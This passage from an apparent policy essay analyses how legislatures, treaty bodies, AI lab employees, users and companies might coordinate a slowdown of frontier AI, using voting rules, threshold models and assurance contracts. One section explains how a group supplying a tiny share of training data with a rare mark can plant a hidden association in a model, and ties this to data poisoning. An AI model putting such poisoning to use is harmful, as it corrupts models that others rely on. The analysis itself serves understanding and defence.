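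The harm from being outvoted also depends on what the vote is about. A company that loses a vote on a 90-day delay loses money, and the legislature can later repeal the delay. People who lose a vote on whether to allow a model that might escape human control could lose their lives. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning would therefore support a simple majority for a temporary delay and a much larger one for permission to take an irreversible risk. In legislatures, however, companies don't need a majority's permission to take such a risk, while stopping them does require a majority. The same reasoning counts against permanent bans by narrow majorities, since a ban could deprive people of cures and other benefits.

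Buchanan and Tullock assume that people cannot predict who will be outvoted. They acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance to a society where one of several permanent groups already dominates. Frontier developers know that a law on frontier AI will restrict them, so they may oppose a rule they would have accepted had they not known whom it would restrict. Buchanan and Tullock also argue that general laws impose smaller external costs than laws that single people out. A law that covers every developer above a certain size is more general than one that names five companies, even if it covers the same five at first.

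### The votes that real laws need

The table shows how many votes some important decisions need when everyone votes.

| Decision | Votes needed | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Most EU laws, in the Council | 15 of 27 governments, with at least 65% of the EU's population | 13 governments, or at least four with more than 35% of the population |
| Passing a bill in the US House | 218 of 435 | 218 |
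| Ending debate on a bill in the US Senate | 60 of 100 | 41 |
| Approving a treaty in the US Senate | 67 of 100 | 34 |
| Overriding a president's veto | 290 of 435 in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate | 146 in the House or 34 in the Senate |

The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments vote, counts both the number of governments in favor and the share of the EU's population they represent. As many as 12 governments can vote against a law and still have to apply it. The European Parliament must also approve most laws.

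A Senate majority can pass a bill, but opponents can usually keep the debate going until 60 senators vote to end it. After their midterm victory, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will be able to pass an AI bill in the House without Republican votes, but will need four Republican senators to end debate in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.

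A treaty with China to slow AI development would also need 11 Republican senators if every Democrat supported it. Presidents often avoid this requirement by making executive agreements, but a later president can cancel those more easily.

Committees make agreement harder still. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI law. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), so they split it into 11 bills. Several months later, none had reached a vote of the full House, though Obernolte hoped for one in December. Any bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

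### State laws and the fight to override them

American states can pass their own AI laws unless Congress stops them. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote showed that almost no senator would defend the moratorium, but it did not show that senators agreed on how to regulate AI. But that December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and denying some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. By June 2026, this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

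California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes these two and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency laws. They help outsiders see what developers are doing but do not limit the speed of development.

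A state law can affect the whole country, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state. In California, 41 of the 80 Assembly members and 21 of the 40 state senators can pass most bills, and with the governor's signature, those bills can change how a developer treats customers everywhere. This makes regulation easier to achieve, but voters in other states have no say in rules that affect them.

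The technology industry wants one national standard. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mainly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

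The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, contains the safety rules from their draft. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. The government could also order an emergency shutdown. In return, states would lose the power to impose their own new obligations in these areas.

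thezvi warns that this version would make enforcement depend on one official in the Commerce Department. If that official did nothing, no state could step in. Congress could therefore end up replacing several working laws with one that nobody enforced.

In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and have it audited. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would protect the state laws but might lose some of the Republican votes the bill would need in the Senate.

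Other bills differ even more. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a federal law on frontier developers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI describe them in detail:

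1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model with unacceptable risks.
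3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, as in the supervision of banks.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators could stop the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

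The fourth principle would turn Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait into a longer, mandatory wait that also applies to its competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The law would have to define "much more capable" carefully. If the wait applied only after a large improvement, a developer could spread the improvement over several models in smaller steps and never have to wait.

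The law would set a minimum standard, and states could go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed it could still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. This would give them a reason to prevent dangers the legislature had not thought of, though liability cannot deter a company from causing a disaster whose damages it could not pay.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that incumbents would write the rules. The largest developers can afford large legal teams, so strict rules could keep new competitors out. He also calls the regulator a single point of failure, because Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down.

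Supporters can answer part of this by exempting small companies. A framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A new company would face no obligations until it was large. But compliance could still favour the biggest developers. If it cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04 percent for one earning $50 billion.

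Exemptions also leave open who writes the rules. According to thezvi, the White House sent its draft framework for testing frontier models to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the summer. Officials need technical advice from these companies, but smaller competitors and the public might object to different parts of the draft. An open hearing and published comments would reduce the three companies' influence while still giving officials access to their expertise.

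Casar thinks that slowing AI down is not enough and that the law must ban systems too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts also criticised the plan for failing to stop the most dangerous advances. So Amodei's principles are too strict for some people whose support a bill might need and too weak for others. A compromise might pass more easily than a ban, but supporters of a ban would probably see little value in a law that regulators could satisfy with weak tests.

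### Why has public support not been enough?

In the November election, more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. This shows that many voters cared about the subject, but not that they wanted slower AI development. Some may have been worried about superintelligence, and others about jobs or the electricity that a nearby data centre uses.

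A clear majority for stricter rules may still disagree about which rules to adopt. Suppose 60 percent of voters want a new law but are split evenly among audits, a waiting period and a ban on superintelligence. If each group rejects the other two plans, each plan has only 20 percent support and none passes, which is the outcome the other 40 percent wanted. A bill that combined the three plans might attract all 60 percent, or it might lose everyone who disliked one part of it.

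Voters also choose representatives, not individual laws. Someone who wants strict AI rules may choose a candidate for their views on taxes or immigration, even if that candidate opposes such rules. The winners still have to get a bill past committees, the Senate and the president. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it could take over part of their work.

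The people who would benefit from a safety law are also harder to organise than the companies that would pay for it. Each voter has little reason to spend time on reducing a small risk that everybody shares, but a company that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a delay has a strong reason to lobby. Lobbying does not always succeed. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, and he signed it anyway.

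The election may have its largest effect in the states. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and now hold 30 governorships. Many of their candidates promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance, but this does not commit them to regulating frontier models.

### One subject under two voting rules

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without human control. Governments have voted on them in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Governments have also discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement.

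Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have supported action on military AI. The table combines votes reported in two United Nations sources, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

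| Vote | For | Against | Countries against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, in the Assembly's disarmament committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| AI in the military, 2025 | 167 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | 118 | 9 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
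| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The two votes on autonomous weapons had almost identical counts, but the opposition in 2026 mattered much more because it included the United States. Governments had also moved from asking for a report in 2023 to calling for negotiations on rules in 2026. The vote on nuclear command shows even more clearly that it matters which countries are opposed, since six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. The 118 governments in favour cannot keep humans in control of other countries' nuclear weapons.

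An Assembly majority also differs from one in a national legislature because it cannot impose a disarmament law on those who vote against it. The United States can legally ignore the October resolution, but an American company must obey an act of Congress.

The weapons convention has moved more slowly. In September 2026, its members agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

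The proposal failed at the convention's November conference. On the 21st, members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The consensus rule gave both countries a reason to stay in the talks, since nobody could outvote them, but it also let them weaken the result.

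Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where a few countries could not block them. Governments negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons this way, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise attract well over a hundred countries but not the ones building the most advanced weapons. It could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and justify, but it would not stop the United States or Russia from using them.

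## How many employees, researchers or users must act together?

Employees, researchers and users have influence because AI companies depend on their work and data, even though they cannot pass laws or sign treaties. One person can reveal a danger, but to stop a project, enough people must withdraw that the company cannot finish it without them. Many will act only if they see others acting, so the outcome can depend on who acts first.

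### How a protest spreads or stalls

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

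If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people with a threshold of *x* or less, and a share *r* has already joined, the share at the next step is *F*(*r*). The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

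Granovetter applies the same reasoning to strikes. Striking with only a few others is risky, so he expects untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones. Silence in an AI company is therefore weak evidence that its staff are content. If 100 researchers would each refuse dangerous work as soon as one colleague did, but nobody would go first, all 100 would keep doing it.

Real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds in which someone with threshold *T* acts with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))) when *L* percent of the group is active. At *m* = 0.2, one of the values they used, a person with a threshold of 2 has a 45 percent chance of joining a lone rioter. Small gaps between people's thresholds then rarely stop a riot, and a riot can even begin without an instigator.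 They also note that Granovetter's article did not test his model on real behaviour. The model explains why protests are hard to predict, but it gives no estimate of how many people must act together in the case of AI companies.

### Can a quarter of a group change the rest?

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired people at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. The partners earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

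The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent of members, an average of 6 percent of the others were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the others switched, and in some groups all of them did. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and most of the others switched only in the group with the extra one.

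Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal figure. Estimates from other research had ranged from 10 to 40 percent. Their participants had no attachment to the old name and lost nothing by switching once others had switched. AI developers might change a format for reporting test results in this way. But a six-week delay costs a company money even if every competitor also delays. The confederates also never gave up, whereas employees who oppose their managers can lose their jobs.

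### What have staff protests achieved?

The table compares four cases. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

| Protest | Who took part | What they risked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signed a letter, roughly 5% of staff, and about a dozen resigned | Little for most signers; their jobs for those who left | Google did not renew the contract |
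| OpenAI staff for Sam Altman's return, November 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 | Little, because Microsoft had offered them jobs | Altman returned within five days |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 signatures so far; about 4% of staff at three companies at first | Little, and about a quarter of the first signers were anonymous | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, September 2026 | One | His job and unvested stock options | More than 100 million views of his posts |

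Google's employees succeeded with about 5 percent of them taking part, partly because they asked for something their employer could do alone. Their protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In June 2018, Google also pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Because managers could withdraw the pledge, keeping it would have required enough employees to remain willing to protest. Protesting had become riskier by then, since Google had fired dozens of employees in 2024 over protests against its cloud contract with Israel.

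The OpenAI letter is the clearest evidence that AI staff have leverage. The board had fired Altman for not being "consistently candid", and the signatories threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned. If they had left, OpenAI would have kept its models but lost most of the people who could improve them.

However, the employees were not asking for a safety measure. They also had financial reasons to sign, because the crisis put a planned sale of their shares at risk. If the same people demanded a slowdown, they would have to accept a loss. Carrying out their original threat would also have moved AI development to another company without stopping it.

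### Counting the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*

The July statement asked only for the tools to pace AI development, so people could sign it without believing that a slowdown was already necessary. thezvi thinks this helped it draw wide support.

The personal comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* show how much the signatories disagree. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is afraid of every path he can see that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown soon. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI is unsure whether the government should focus on automated research. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warns that many plans for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands. Nobody can therefore use the number of signatures to estimate how many employees would stop work.

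Support also varied between companies. According to a count quoted by thezvi and based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, 9.8 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The staff numbers include people who do not build models, and thezvi says that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people signed. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but SpaceX's AI unit was absent.

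Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed, hopes that coordination will become possible once people in every laboratory and in both the United States and China see that the others also want to slow down. In Granovetter's terms, a public list helps people with high thresholds discover that enough others agree. But 1,134 people had signed by the end of the first day, and only about 250 have joined since. The organisers, who included the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI according to The Decoder, may already have reached most of those who agreed. If so, the list may have shown employees how many others agreed without persuading many new people.

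### Signing, resigning and stopping work

One employee can inform the public by resigning. Coxon, who had signed the July statement, had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was harder to dismiss as self-interested because he gave up his options. Amodei published his call for pacing four days later, but AI agents had been breaking into other companies' systems all summer, so nobody can tell how much Coxon influenced that call.

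A person who is free to disclose a specific hidden danger could have more effect than one who gives a general warning. The Hill reported that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking freely. Legal protection for whistleblowers could therefore matter more than recruiting additional signatories.

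Signatures are additive because each one adds a little evidence of what staff think. A work stoppage is a threshold goal because it achieves little until the company cannot do without the people who have stopped. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, and a training run needs at least 30 of its 40 pretraining specialists. Eleven of those specialists, about 0.2 percent of the staff, can stop the run by refusing to work on it. If 2,000 salespeople and office staff walked out instead, the company would lose revenue, but the run could continue.

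A stoppage at one company delays the frontier only until the nearest competitor catches up. If a three-month hold required three developers to stop, and each had a team like this one, 33 specialists could in principle bring it about. They would have to be the right 33, and their employers could hire replacements or move other researchers onto the work. If replacing them took two months, the hold would end a month early.

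Automation would weaken this leverage. If AI systems did enough of the work that a run needed only 10 of the 40 specialists, 31 would have to refuse instead of 11. Researchers who hope to slow recursive self-improvement by withholding scarce skills may therefore have less leverage once it is under way.

Resignations can also make a stoppage less likely. Suppose three of the 40 specialists would refuse to work even if nobody else did, five more would join those three, and another three would join once eight had stopped. Together they are the 11 needed to stop the run. If one of the first three resigns in protest, only two remain, and none of the others will join them. The resignation helps a stoppage only if its publicity makes the remaining colleagues more willing to act. A pledge to stop work only if enough colleagues also stop would reduce the danger of acting alone.

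### Why did biologists manage to stop?

American microbiologists paused recombinant DNA work almost unanimously in 1974, without a law. That July, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could copy itself. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. About 150 people at the Asilomar conference then agreed to replace it with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

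Several things made the moratorium possible. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the eleven scientists who called for it included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the method. Scientists gave up only a few experiments for several months. They had no products to sell, and anyone who ignored the moratorium would have had to admit it to get credit for the results. Public agencies provided much of the money and could later make safety rules a condition of funding. An accident might also have infected the researchers.

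In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life without strong evidence that it would be safe. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They thought such bacteria were probably at least ten years away, so agreeing meant giving up much less than abandoning a finished product would. The agreement has not yet been seriously tested, because nobody can make mirror bacteria.

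Frontier AI also has few developers, but it lacks most of the other conditions. The companies have billions of dollars at stake and can profit from dangerous work while keeping it secret. Private investors pay for most of the research, and executives, not individual scientists, decide whether to stop. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

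AI researchers could probably agree not to run experiments with little commercial value, such as training a model specifically to design new pathogens, because few companies would lose anything. A norm against using AI to improve AI would be much harder to establish, since companies already expect large gains from doing so. The history of mirror life suggests that researchers should try to agree on such limits before anyone has a product that depends on crossing them.

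### Can users change a model through their data?

A very small number of users can influence a company's models if they supply some of its training data. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar et al., 2023) considers a group that adds a rare mark to its data and gives every marked item the same label. For example, freelancers on a job platform might all put an unusual symbol in their résumés and list the same skill. They succeed if the model learns to assign that skill to any résumé with the symbol.

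Let *α* be the group's share of the training data and *ξ* the share of ordinary data that already contains the mark. *Δ* is the largest gap, for marked items in the ordinary data, between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the label the group wants. If the company trains the best possible classifier, the group can reach a success rate *S* when

*α* ≥ *Δξ* / (1 − *S* + *Δξ*)

Suppose the group wants a guaranteed success rate of at least 90 percent and *Δ* has its maximum value of 1. If 0.1 percent of ordinary résumés contain the symbol, the group must supply 1 percent of the data. If 0.01 percent contain it, the group must supply 0.1 percent, and if 5 percent contain it, the group must supply a third. Without the guarantee, a smaller group might also reach that rate.

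Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on nearly 30,000 résumés by training a language model to recognise ten computing skills. When they added a symbol and changed the labels, they could control the model's predictions by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés (less than 0.5 percent). When they changed only the text, they had to alter about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the desired label. The model then included that label among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

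The result holds only if the mark is rare and the company trains on the data without removing the mark. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group's success rate could fall from nearly 100 percent when it acted alone to nearly 25 percent when others acted at the same time. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) reports that a group's success depends on the number of its members as well as their share of the total, so larger platforms may be easier to influence.

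This does not show that users can make AI safe. The freelancers control what the model does with marked résumés, but someone asking a model for help with a biological weapon would leave out the mark. Making a model refuse every such request requires changing its behaviour far more broadly. Hardt and colleagues also analyse a strategy that could steer a whole model towards a chosen target, but the group would have to see the model at each step of training and adjust the group's data in response. Ordinary users of a frontier model cannot do this.

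A small malicious group could use the same methods. Hardt and colleagues note that their work is closely related to data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model through its training data. If a fraction of a percent of contributors can plant a hidden association in a model, then keeping the data clean is a weakest-link goal, and the company has to protect it by checking the data it trains on.

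Free riding is another obstacle. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining costs *c*, members receive a benefit equal to the success rate *S*, and outsiders receive a fraction *γ* of that benefit. Joining is worthwhile only when *S* exceeds *c*/(1 − *γ*). If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders receive half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once the success rate exceeds 40 percent. If outsiders receive 90 percent, the required success rate is 200 percent, which is impossible. Protection from an AI disaster would benefit members and outsiders equally, so a safety campaign would have to rely on people who care about others or offer something that only members receive.

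## How can parties commit when each will act only if others do?

A developer that would slow down only if enough others did can make a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if specific parties, or a certain number of them, also act. The best-known kind is the assurance contract, which crowdfunding websites use when they collect pledges for a project but charge nobody unless the pledges reach a target.

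An assurance contract for an AI slowdown would work in four steps:

1. An organiser sets out what each signatory must do, for how long, and how many signatures, *k*, the pledge needs.
2. Developers sign. Until *k* of them have signed, nobody has to do anything.
3. If *k* sign before the deadline, all the signatories slow down on the same date.
4. If fewer than *k* sign, the pledge lapses and everyone carries on as before.

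Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there are ten developers, and each one that slows down loses 2.5 but gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. A developer that slows down alone ends up with −1.5. A pledge that needs seven signatures prevents this, because nobody slows down until seven have signed.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok added a bonus in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). If the pledge misses its target, the organiser pays the bonus to everyone who signed. The table shows one developer's payoffs with and without a bonus of 0.5.

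| Other developers that sign | Not signing | Signing the ordinary pledge | Signing the pledge with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

A developer that expects only three others to sign gains nothing by signing the ordinary pledge, so it may not sign. If all ten think this way, the pledge fails even though they would all have gained from its success. The bonus gives each developer a reason to sign even when it expects failure. If enough sign, the pledge succeeds and the organiser pays nothing. If it fails, the organiser pays the bonus to at most six signatories. In laboratory experiments, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) found that such bonuses made crowdfunding succeed more often, even when only early contributors could receive them.

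Neither version stops developers from free riding when the pledge does not need their signatures. Once seven others have signed, a developer gets 7 by staying out and only 5.5 by signing. The likely result is seven signatories and three free riders, with a total gain of 52.5 out of a possible 75. This is still much better than the 22.5 from the stable three-member treaty with the same payoffs.

The organiser could stop free riding by requiring all ten signatures, since each developer would then get 7.5 by signing and nothing by refusing. But this would also give every developer a veto. If each is 95 percent likely to sign, all ten sign only 60 percent of the time, while at least seven sign 99.9 percent of the time.

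An assurance contract removes the fear of going first, but the pledge still needs enforcement after it takes effect. Any of the seven signatories could raise its payoff from 4.5 to 6 by breaking its promise while the other six kept theirs. Courts can normally enforce a contract between companies, but Felstead's warning about antitrust law applies to this one. Governments have no court that could force them to keep slowing down.

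### A conditional pledge for researchers

Researchers could use the same device to stop work together. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, suggests a pledge that would take effect only if at least *N* employees at each frontier company signed it. Every signatory would then stop advancing AI capabilities for at least *K* months. They could take leave, walk out, or do only safety research. The proposal leaves *N* and *K* open and recommends first surveying researchers to find out which version, if any, they would sign.

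The provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The pledge needs *N* signatures at every company, so it is a weakest-link goal between companies. If each company had a 90 percent chance of reaching *N*, all seven would reach it only 48 percent of the time. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise the chance to 59 percent, but the stoppage would gain less time. One commenter estimated that the developers he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI.

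The trigger also counts employees regardless of their roles. In the earlier example, 11 of 40 pretraining specialists could stop a training run, while 2,000 salespeople and office staff could not. A pledge that counted only people with scarce skills would better indicate whether a walkout would slow anything down, but its signatories would be easier to identify.

Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. A website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the companies. If *N* were 50 and the site showed 27, 98 and 125 signatures at three companies, everyone could see that one company was keeping the pledge from taking effect, but not which one.

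This secrecy protects people from their managers, but they have to trust a count they cannot check. The author has found no way to confirm someone's work email address without any risk that the employer finds out. The pledge also has to let people withdraw, for instance when they change jobs. Some may sign to make a point and then withdraw as the count approaches the trigger, which would make a high count less reassuring to everyone else.

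The survey and the walkout would both raise legal difficulties. The survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and so a university or similar partner, because it would ask identifiable people about sensitive plans that could cost them their jobs. Anyone who then walked out could be fired. American labour law protects many employees who strike over pay or working conditions, but it is less clear whether it protects those who strike over dangers to the public. Fired researchers on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China could face scrutiny from their government as well as their employer.

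Money could reduce some of these risks. Tabarrok's bonus pays people when a pledge fails, but researchers would lose most if it succeeded and they had to walk out. A strike fund would suit them better, although it could not replace a lost visa. If 11 people at each of the seven companies stopped work for three months and the fund replaced $50,000 a month in pay for each person, it would cost about $11.6 million.

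The author hopes that even a pledge that never took effect would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry should not regulate itself. However, few signatures could mean either that few researchers want a pause or that many do but cannot afford to lose their jobs.

### Company promises that depend on rivals

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that companies that want to slow down can do so without anybody's approval, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. This is true of a company that wants to slow down regardless of what its rivals do, but it doesn't help one that wants to slow down only if they do too.

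In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow its work or halt it for a while, provided that rivals with models close to the frontier did so too and others could verify this. The statement, which Felstead quotes, is closer to a forecast than a promise. It does not specify which developers count as near the frontier, how many of them must slow down, or for how long.

Even firm conditional promises can leave everyone waiting. Suppose A promises to slow down if B does, and B promises to slow down if A does. Both keep their promises if they both slow down, but also if they both race, because then neither condition is met. An assurance contract solves this by making each promise depend on the other party's signature instead of its slowdown, and by setting a common starting date. The temporary solo pause that Irving proposes could also work, since one company's pause would meet the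 other's condition.

A condition can also be so demanding that a promise rarely applies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. In the earlier example of five developers, the leader is only one month ahead, so if a significant lead meant six months, no developer would have to pause, however worried they were.

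In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Such a promise depends on the company's own judgement rather than on what rivals do, and outsiders would find that judgement hard to check.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

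Such a clause can keep standards high if it deters rivals from lowering theirs. Suppose two developers face the earlier prisoner's dilemma every month. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 2 if neither is, and a developer that cuts corners alone gets 4. Over a year, each developer gets 36 if both stay careful. A developer that cuts corners from the start gets 48 if its rival never responds, but only 28 if the rival starts cutting corners too after two months. The threat of matching therefore gives a developer a reason to stay careful, but only if it expects its rivals to respond and expects to be worse off when everyone is careless. A developer that cares little about the danger may not be deterred.

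If deterrence fails, the effect of relaxing safeguards depends on the type of danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use the least protected model that is capable enough to help, so once such a model is available, weaker safeguards on another model may add little risk. With accidents, each developer adds its own risk. In the example of ten developers with separate risks of a loss-of-control disaster, the total yearly risk is 13.2 percent when nine follow the safety standard. It would rise to 40.1 percent if those nine gave up the standard because the tenth had refused it. A clause like OpenAI's is much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control, but OpenAI's framework covers both hacking and AI self-improvement.

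Mistakes can also pull standards down. If a developer has five careful rivals and a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging each one careless, it has a 23 percent chance of making at least one mistake. When several companies have clauses that let them relax their standards if a rival is careless, one company's mistaken relaxation could give the others a real reason to relax.

### Entry-into-force clauses

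Treaties usually make commitments conditional through an entry-into-force clause, which states how many countries, or which ones, must ratify the treaty before it binds any of them. Countries can therefore ratify without fear of being bound alone.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed at least 11 ratifications to take effect, from parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. Few countries had to ratify, but the consumption requirement meant that the treaty could not start without most of the large consumers. It also meant that countries with more than a third of consumption could have blocked the treaty by not ratifying. The treaty took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

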